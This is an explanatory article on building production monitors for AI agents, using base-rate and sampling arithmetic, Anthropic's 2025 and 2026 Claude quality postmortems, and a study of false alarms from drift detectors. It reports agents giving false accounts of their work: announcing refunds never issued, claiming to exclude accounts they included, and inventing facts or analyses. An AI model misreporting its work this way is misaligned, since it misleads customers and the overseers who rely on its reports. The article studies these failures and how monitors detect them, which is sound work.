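# Setting agent monitors from production metrics: quality drift, guardrail trigger rates, cost and latency

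## What an agent monitor is and how its alarms go wrong

An agent monitor is a rule that watches one measurement of an AI agent's work and acts when that measurement meets a set condition, by sending an alert, asking a person to look or stopping the work. An agent here means an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a browser. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and query business data, often producing more work than staff could read, so monitors select a part for people to check. A monitor can raise a false alarm by acting when nothing is wrong, or it can fail to act on a real problem, which is called a miss. How often each error happens depends on the monitor, how rare bad work is and how much the measurement varies on an ordinary day.

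### A refund agent and its traces

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, checks the delivery date, calls the payment system to send the money back and writes to the customer. Handling refund requests is a workflow, a recurring kind of job that a team gives to an agent. The kettle case, from start to finish, is one run of that workflow. The trace is the record of that run, including its model calls, tool calls, timings, outputs and tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and most providers charge by the token.

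Traces increasingly follow a shared format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how software should record an agent's operations, each as a timed entry called a span. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* lists what a trace must contain before the company's service can score it, including the prompts, responses, system instructions and definitions of the available tools. Without this content, a team could tell from durations and token counts that the kettle run took 40 seconds, but not whether the refund was right.

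### Failures that finish without an error

Operators of ordinary servers watch latency (how long a response takes), availability, throughput and error rates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, explains that these metrics are not enough for systems built on learned models, which can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. In the shop, the agent might write that the money is on its way without ever calling the payment system, and the server dashboard would show no fault because every request returned normally.

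This failure is common in tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In one airline run, the agent announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success. It made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. This suggests that an independent check suppresses the failure, though the evidence rests on a single domain with 15 cases.

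Agents that query data fail just as quietly. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026)

[Correction: the last sentence above repeats its title by mistake. The paragraph should read as follows.]

Agents that query data can also fail without raising an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* gives the examples of a database query that runs but groups the results by the wrong key, and an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query includes them.

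Evidence from live use is scarcer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 configuration checks kept passing during most of them. In one incident, a logging fault replaced the notes a model was meant to summarise with error messages, from which the model made up an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the incidents. Wu ran the system and classified its failures without independent annotators. The study also counted only incidents that had a silent phase, so it cannot show how many failures the tests stopped.

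### The signals on live traffic

Langfuse's *Monitoring*, a guide from a company that sells tracing software, separates operational metrics, which are standard fields of a trace, from quality scores, which a team has to add. Another signal comes from guardrails, which are automatic checks that block or change an input, output or action. In the invented shop, for example, a guardrail blocks any refund above €200. A guardrail's trigger rate is the share of actions or runs on which it fires.

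| Signal | Example in the refund workflow | Runs that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Seconds from request to final message | Every traced run |
| Tokens and cost | Tokens used, and their price | Every traced run |
| Tool errors | A failed call to the payment system | Every traced run, though a call that the agent never made leaves no error |
| Guardrail firings | A blocked refund of €250 | Every run that passes through the guardrail |
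| Judge scores | A mark for following the returns policy | Usually a sample |
| User feedback | A thumbs down, a retry, a request for a human | Only runs where the customer reacts |

A judge is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Online evaluation means scoring live runs as they happen or soon after, rather than testing on a fixed set before release. Each score requires another model call, so teams often score only a sample of runs. Google Cloud's service typically runs every ten minutes, and the customer sets the percentage of traffic to score and a cap on the number of runs.

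A random sample represents the whole workflow within a margin of error, but user feedback does not, because customers decide when to give it. A customer who believes a false refund message has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. Judging only selected runs creates a similar bias. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, fixed rules run first and a judge examines only the runs they escalate, which reduces the number of model calls. The system also discards any evidence that the judge does not quote word for word from the output, which reduces invented objections. However, scores from escalated runs cannot be used to estimate average quality.

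Judge scores can also be wrong. Advani tested how well five judge models, with several prompts, detected false success, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, but it lost much of that accuracy when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

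### From a signal to a trigger

A monitor's trigger is the condition that makes it act, usually a threshold on a metric. A baseline is the recorded normal level and variation of that metric for one workflow. Supervision is the wider set of rules for which actions or runs a person or automated check must approve, review or halt. In the invented shop, the baseline might show that 99% of refund runs finish within three minutes. A monitor could then alert at five minutes, while the supervision rules send every refund above €200 to a member of staff, however quickly the run finished.

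Naveed and colleagues note that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. Fifteen of their sources report problems with thresholds and alert quality, including noisy alerts that engineers stop responding to. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

Some monitors evaluate one run at a time. They can stop a bad refund before the money moves, and their usefulness depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. Others track a rate across many runs, such as the daily share of refunds that a judge passes. A rate monitor cannot identify the faulty run, but it can reveal quality drift, a change over time in how good an agent's work is, without any outright error. The main difficulty with rate monitors is that the rate also varies by chance.

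### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Take 10,000 invented refund runs, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. It flags 9 bad runs and about 100 good ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. In general:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of runs that are bad), r is recall (the share of bad runs the monitor catches) and f is the false-alarm rate among good runs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitors, uses the same formula to estimate precision at realistic base rates.

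A detector that is precise in testing can be much less precise when failures are rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for its failure detectors on airline and retail tasks, but 144 of the 165 test runs had failed. With recall of 63% and false alarms on 10% of good runs, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did.

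The precision of Advani's classifier also depends on the base rate. In a comparison where about 7% of runs were false successes, the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. If the base rate were 0.5%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to about 6%.

Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a team should choose the threshold based on how many false alarms it can review: a team that can review 100 in every 10,000 runs can accept a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Some monitors cannot reach such a target. If a judge gives its worst score to 3% of good runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

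Coarse scores can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, but 25 of its 48 monitor configurations and repeats raised no alert on any test run. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that alerting at that level would have exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate. Other monitors stay silent because their checks are broken. Wu found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and passed every time. To prevent this, Wu deliberately broke the system and confirmed that each new check fired.

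### How far a rate moves by chance

A rate measured on a limited number of runs varies even when nothing has changed. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the underlying rate and n the number of runs. If a guardrail in the invented shop normally fires on 2% of 400 daily runs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of ordinary days fall within two standard errors, roughly between 0.6% and 3.4%, so a day at 3% is unremarkable. With 10,000 runs a day the standard error shrinks to 0.14 points, and 3% would be a clear departure.

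Sampling makes the problem worse. If a judge scores only 20 of the 400 runs and normally passes 90%, the standard error is 6.7 points, so a day at 80% is weak evidence that quality fell. The formula also assumes that runs are independent and share the same underlying rate. One customer who retries ten times, or a different mix of requests on Mondays, can make the actual variation larger than the formula predicts, and a trigger that ignores this will raise false alarms.

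Both calculations apply when a team counts the alarms of a single-run monitor. The monitor with 8% precision raises about 109 alarms per 10,000 runs, with a standard error of about 10. If bad runs rose from 10 to 100, the count would reach about 189, a clear increase, even though more than half of the alarms would still be false. A rise from 10 bad runs to 20 would add only nine alarms, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. And if customers began to phrase requests differently, so that false alarms went from 1% to 1.5% of good runs, the count would climb to about 159 even though the agent's work had not changed. A team therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether the agent has become worse or the monitor less accurate.

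## Two declines in Claude's quality that monitoring missed, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two accounts of declines in Claude's quality that lasted weeks before engineers found the causes. In August and September 2025, faults on the company's servers degraded some of Claude's responses. In March and April 2026, changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, made the agent worse, although the company says its servers and models were working normally. Users noticed both declines first. The accounts include enough dates and percentages to estimate how hard each decline was to see in a metric, but outsiders do not have the server data to check them.

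### Three server faults in 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

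Although the fault affected few requests, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Each user sends many messages, so a rare fault can reach a large share of users. If 1% of messages went wrong independently, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once. The real errors were not independent, because a server that had wrongly received a request was also likely to receive the follow-ups. As a result, some users got a long series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

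Two more bugs appeared in late August. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. Around the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes caused a step that should quickly find the most probable tokens to return completely wrong ones. Whether it appeared depended on which operations had run before that step and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

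Engineers rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September and deployed a routing fix on 4 September. They removed the compiler fault from one model after another, finishing on or after 12 September.

### Why Anthropic's checks did not catch them

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releases it to a small "canary" group before everyone else. Engineers also spot-check it. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a small real decline.

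Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. An evaluation that scores only the final result gives full marks to an agent that writes a broken line of code, sees the error and repairs it. The trace may still show a failed tool call, an extra step or extra tokens, but Anthropic does not mention tracking those.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. The company limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not simply open the bad conversations to see what had gone wrong.

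The remaining evidence was user complaints, which began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load balancing change, because such changes are routine. A chart of daily complaints with every deployment marked would have shown that the two coincided, though not that one caused the other.

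### How an average hides a small fault

Suppose a judge passes 90% of normal Sonnet 4 responses and 60% of misrouted ones. These pass rates are invented; Anthropic published none. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.8% of 30 points, or 0.24 points, from 90% to 89.76%.

To tell such a fall from chance, the team needs a small standard error. Near a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.3/√n for n scored requests. A fall equals three standard errors when:

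n = 9 × p(1 − p) / (s × d)²

Here p is the normal pass rate, s is the share of requests affected, and d is the fall in the pass rate among those requests.

| What the team scores | Fall in the pass rate | Scored requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 0.24 points | About 140,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 4.8 points | About 350 |
| Misrouted requests only | 30 points | 9 |

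The share s is squared, so a fault that affects half as many requests takes four times as many scores to detect. From 5 to 29 August, a team that scored a few thousand responses a day and watched only the average would have had almost no chance of noticing the fault. By 31 August, a few hundred scores could have been enough to detect it.

These numbers are minimums. A trigger set at three standard errors catches a fall of exactly that size only half the time, and catching it 90% of the time takes about twice as many scores. Nine requests are also too few for the formula to be accurate. With 25 misrouted requests and a trigger at 18 passes or fewer, a monitor would catch the invented fault about 93% of the time and raise a false alarm on about 1% of healthy samples. These calculations also don't account for a judge's mistakes, which would raise the numbers further.

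A team can split a metric by segment, such as server type, without scoring more traffic. A random sample of about 1,100 requests would contain nine misrouted ones, so sorting it by server type would detect the fault as well as an unsorted sample 125 times as large. The team does have to record the right details in each trace. Here it would have needed both the server type and the request length, because the million-token servers also handled long requests that belonged there. Anthropic's customers could not see which server had answered, but they could have compared whole conversations, since the fault tended to persist within one.

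More segments also mean more false alarms. If a healthy segment normally passes 90% of requests, a sample of nine will contain five passes or fewer about 0.8% of the time. A team that used five passes or fewer as its trigger and watched 100 such segments would get at least one false alarm in more than half of its checks. To reduce false alarms, it can use a stricter trigger, collect larger samples, or score a second batch from any segment that looks bad before calling anyone.

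Some faults leave a trace so specific that a monitor can detect them even when they affect few replies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one reply in 100,000 to an English question normally contains Thai characters, and a bug raises this to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 replies, a team would expect 0.1 cases normally and 10 with the bug. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test costs little to run and needs no judge, but someone has to think of the symptom first.

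### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code consists of a model and an application around it. The application controls which instructions the model receives, how much of the earlier conversation it sees, and how much effort it puts into reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the spring 2026 decline to three changes in this application.

| Change | Dates | Traffic affected | Expected effect on cost and latency |
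|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Fewer tokens, shorter waits |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions on the same models that had been idle for over an hour | Savings as designed, extra cost in practice |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Fewer tokens |

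Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. Staff therefore knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and the company eventually reversed its decision.

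The deletion of reasoning was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

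This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, a condition few tests reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

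The length limit was one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final response. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

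Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but, as in 2025, at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### How many tests it takes to see a 3% drop

Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or its starting score. Suppose that Claude Code normally completes 80% of a set of coding tasks, and a new system prompt reduces this to 77%. To compare two versions, a team can calculate the number of tasks that each version must attempt:

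n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of the two versions. The 1.96 is for 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. For pass rates of 80% and 77%, n is about 2,900 tasks per version. If "3%" meant 3% of the starting score, a fall from 80% to 77.6%, n would be about 4,500.

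With 200 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point drop. A test of this size would detect the drop only about 11% of the time, so a result of "no regression" is weak evidence against a drop.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because hard tasks then affect both scores equally. If the new version failed 5% of tasks that the old one passed, and passed 2% that the old one failed, about 600 tasks would be enough. However, the same version can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If this variation made the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, the team would need about 1,700 tasks. Repeating each task several times and averaging the results reduces the variation, but each repetition adds the cost of another run.

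Adding evaluations causes the same problem as adding segments. A team that runs 20 independent evaluations on two equally good versions, each at 5% significance, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one significant drop. A single bad result among many could be a coincidence. Here, two models showed the same drop, which makes coincidence less likely, and removing one line from a prompt takes little effort even if the alarm was false.

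Live traffic could supply the missing runs, since 2,900 is a small sample for Anthropic, which serves millions of users. But a benchmark can run a known set of tests on the finished code, and live tasks rarely come with a known correct answer to check against. A live monitor therefore has to rely on a judge, what the user does next, or a measurement such as cost.

### Whether a cost metric could have raised the alarm

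The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also made sessions more expensive. Claude Code relies on prompt caching, where the server stores its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuses it on the next turn. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* explains that the cached text must match the new request exactly from the start, so a change anywhere makes the cache unusable from there on. Each time the bug removed old reasoning from the middle of a conversation, the server had to process everything after that point again. Anthropic believes these cache misses caused the separate complaints that subscribers were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

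Anthropic already had a cost monitor that might have exposed the quality fault. The company runs alerts on its cache hit rate, the share of input that it can reuse, and treats a low rate as an incident. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's description of this practice on 20 February 2026, five weeks before the bug shipped. Anthropic does not say in its postmortem whether the alert fired, but it does say that users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

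If the bug affected only a small share of requests, that could explain why an alert on the overall hit rate did not fire. In a hypothetical example, 5% of requests come from sessions that were once idle for an hour, and the bug cuts their hit rate from 95% to 60%. The overall rate then falls by 1.75 points. With millions of requests, chance would explain almost none of that fall, but the hit rate also changes when users switch models or work in longer sessions. If it normally moves by two points from day to day, a fall of 1.75 points will not stand out. A separate measurement of the idle sessions would show a fall of 35 points.

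How much traffic the bug affected is unknown. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post on the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left idle and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is only one developer, but if his habit is common, the bug affected a larger share of traffic than in the example.

The timing of the complaints is a larger problem for the inference. On 24 March, two days before the bug shipped, PiunikaWeb's *Claude Max subscribers left frustrated after usage limits drained rapidly* (2026) reported that familiar workflows had started to use up subscribers' limits. On 26 March, MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) described a subscriber whose usage had jumped from 21% to 100% on one prompt. It also mentioned a caching bug from less than a month earlier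 and a promotion that doubled limits outside peak hours until 28 March.

ITdaily's *Anthropic investigates Claude Code usage limits* reported that Anthropic called the problem its top priority. The company had earlier attributed it to tighter limits at busy times and to users running sessions with very long contexts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic said the company had fixed some bugs but that none had caused incorrect billing.

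Another change may have affected the cache. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developers' blog post, describes Sean Swanson's analysis of 119,866 requests, which found that on 6 March Claude Code began storing much of the cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the change was deliberate. The blog later concluded that the postmortem had replaced this explanation with the bug, but the bug cannot have caused the change in the logs, which began 20 days before the bug shipped.

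A rise in cost in late March therefore had several possible causes, most of them unrelated to the quality of Claude's work. Engineers might have found the bug sooner if a cost alert had led them to check idle sessions, but the alert could not have shown that the agent was losing its earlier reasoning.

A cost monitor that alerts only on increases would have missed the other two changes, because both were meant to reduce token use. Lower effort made Claude Code faster and cheaper, but users found it less intelligent. A monitor that also alerts on unexpected decreases would catch an accidental change like this. When the decrease is intended, as it was here, staff will probably dismiss the alert, so they have to measure quality separately.

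Subscribers can run a cost check themselves because Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains how to find one's own cache hit rate. A user's own rate is not averaged with other users' sessions, but the user needs earlier figures to compare it with.

### A baseline rebuilt from one team's logs

One group of users did go back to its own records. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers linked the GitHub account to Laurenzo through a LinkedIn post. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on the team had had similar experiences.

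The developer Ben Vanik posted the full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the username benvanik (2026). It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls. Vanik had Claude write the report from the logs.

Claude Code's logs record each time the agent reads or edits a file, which gave the team a measure of careful work that needs no judge. The audit compares a "good" period with a "degraded" one:

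| Measurement | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

All three moved in the direction that users described, and a team could have watched any of them live. But the early period is a weak baseline because it contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later one, and it was not stable. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 the following week, before the supposed decline began. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, on ten projects, in March, so some of the fall in reading could reflect different tasks.

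Other figures in the report are less reliable. Vanik built a script that stops Claude from ending a task with phrases such as "should I continue?" or "known limitation". It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and the report gives the number before that date as zero. But Vanik wrote the script in response to these incidents, so apparently it was not running in the good period and the zero was not measured. *Thinking Depth Regression* also reports zero false alarms from the script, but Vanik doesn't describe checking the alarms, and the list of phrases includes "existing bug", which an agent can use truthfully.

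The report also estimates that Claude Code's requests rose 80-fold from February to March, while Vanik typed almost the same number of prompts. The February logs contain 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts. Each prompt should lead to at least one request, so most of the February data is probably missing and the comparison is unreliable.

Small segments can easily mislead, as the audit's comparison by time of day shows. The audit reports that the gap between the hours with the most and least reasoning widened from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold, and suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. But the highest value comes from an hour with only 13 recorded blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the gap in the later period is still 2.6-fold.

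### Anthropic's answer and what remains disputed

The audit's central claim was that Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning and then hidden the cut by removing reasoning from users' logs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and posted the same reply to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked the authors for the analysis but said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, and that Claude still reasoned as before.

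Cherny named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how long it reasons at each step. In early March it lowered the default effort level. Users could reverse both changes in their settings. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cherny said Anthropic had told users about the effort change in a pop-up, but that many users complained the company had not made the change clear.

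Hidden logs do not explain all of the audit's evidence, because the audit estimated that typical reasoning had already shrunk by 67% in late February, and Anthropic began to hide the text only in March. The estimate came from a code attached to each block of reasoning, whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning. Adaptive thinking could account for the reduction, and shorter reasoning on easy steps need not make the work worse. But a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, told Cherny that the problems had continued with maximum effort and with adaptive thinking switched off. Neither side published a controlled comparison that would settle this.

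Cherny changed position after reading five sessions from another user. Cherny later commented that these sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default was not the cause. On the steps where Claude had made up facts, such as a version number, adaptive thinking had allotted no reasoning, while steps with deep reasoning were correct. Five sessions, chosen because the user had complained about them, cannot show how often this happened. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the causes in its postmortem two weeks later, and did not explain why. Other users objected that the GitHub complaint remained closed while Cherny was describing a possible fault elsewhere.

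The three causes in the postmortem can explain part of the later decline in the audit's logs, but not its beginning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that the symptoms in the audit align closely with those causes, but the dates fit less well. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort setting. The data end on 1 April, within a week of the caching bug's release and before the length limit existed.

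Vanik tried to extend the baseline further back but could not, because Claude had deleted the January logs that held most of that month's work. Noxa also warned that Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days by default. Users who had not kept copies could compare only from memory, so they could not show whether the problems they complained about were normal variation.

### What Anthropic changed

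After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening privacy. On the servers with the compiler fault, engineers replaced the fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

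These measures suited server faults. In 2026 the servers were working, and an evaluation that prompted the model directly would have received a normal answer. A test could find the caching bug only if it used the released version of Claude Code, left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns.

After the second incident, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers have. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. The company improved its automated code review. When engineers tested it on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers.

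Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quoted Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, who welcomed the fixes but complained that they had taken a month. Other customers still suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied that it deliberately degrades its models, and attributed the decline to the causes in the postmortem.

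Anthropic also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable. A gradual release lets a company compare users on the new version with users on the old one over the same days, so a busy week or a wave of complaints affects both groups. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% still takes about 2,900 scored runs in each group. A comparison of all users could also have missed the caching bug, unless Anthropic had separated out the sessions that had been idle for an hour.

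## Drift detectors that raise alarms when nothing has changed

In both of Anthropic's incidents, a real decline looked like ordinary variation. A monitor can also report ordinary variation as a change. Many teams watch production data with drift detectors, programs that compare recent data with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise an alarm when the data have not changed.

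### An experiment without drift

Singh tested the detectors on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 US census records with 14 columns. On each of 30 simulated days, every detector compared a batch of records with a fixed reference set. Singh drew the batches at random from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh ran each setting five times with different random draws. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

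| Detector | What it compares | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | The share of records in each range of a column | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS) | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a column | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Whole records, all columns together | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
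| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | Whole records, all columns together | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial validation | Whether a classifier can tell new records from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

PSI raised an alarm on 0.4 days at 250 records and on none from 300 upwards.

A detector can raise few false alarms and still miss real drift. MMD raised few over the month, but it missed every change in a second experiment, in which Singh gradually raised the values in the age column over ten days. With a shift of 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and PSI on 84%, but MMD raised none.

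### Why PSI reacts to small batches

Lenders use PSI to check whether current borrowers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. It sorts the values of a column into bins and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the new batch in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of the reference set. PSI is zero when all the shares match. Suppose 50% of runs in the invented refund workflow are normally short, 30% medium and 20% long. Of today's 50 runs, 20 (40%) are short, 18 (36%) medium and 12 (24%) long. The three terms are 0.022, 0.011 and 0.007, so PSI is about 0.04.

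Chance alone produces a value of this size. When the differences are small, each term is close to (p − q)²/q. If nothing has changed, the average of (p − q)² is the squared standard error, q(1 − q)/n, so each bin adds (1 − q)/n on average. The shares q sum to 1, so the total over B bins is:

average PSI ≈ (B − 1) / n

With three bins and 50 runs, the average is 0.04, which matches the example. Singh used ten bins, which gives an average of 0.18 for 50 records, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. Ordinary variation then pushes a single column over the threshold in about 35% of checks.

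The formula assumes a large reference set. If the reference set has only m records, the average rises to (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins, a new workflow with 50 baseline runs and 50 live runs would have an average PSI of about 0.36, even if the agent's work had not changed.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action and one above 0.25 may call for a new model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, lists a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. Neither rule accounts for sample size.

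Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches for each sample size. With ten bins and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches of 50 records but only 0.9% of batches of 100. With a moderate real change, PSI reached that threshold in 55% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500. The same threshold can therefore produce frequent alarms on a small workflow and almost none on a large one.

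### Many columns, every day

With a false-alarm rate of 35%, a detector that checked one column would raise an alarm on about 11 days out of 30. Singh's PSI detector did so on all 30, probably because any of the 14 columns could trigger it, although Singh does not state how the columns combine into a daily alarm. For m independent checks, each with false-alarm rate f:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^m

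With 14 columns and a false-alarm rate f of 35% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8% a day. At a rate of 5%, the chance would still be 51%, so there would be false alarms on about 15 days a month.

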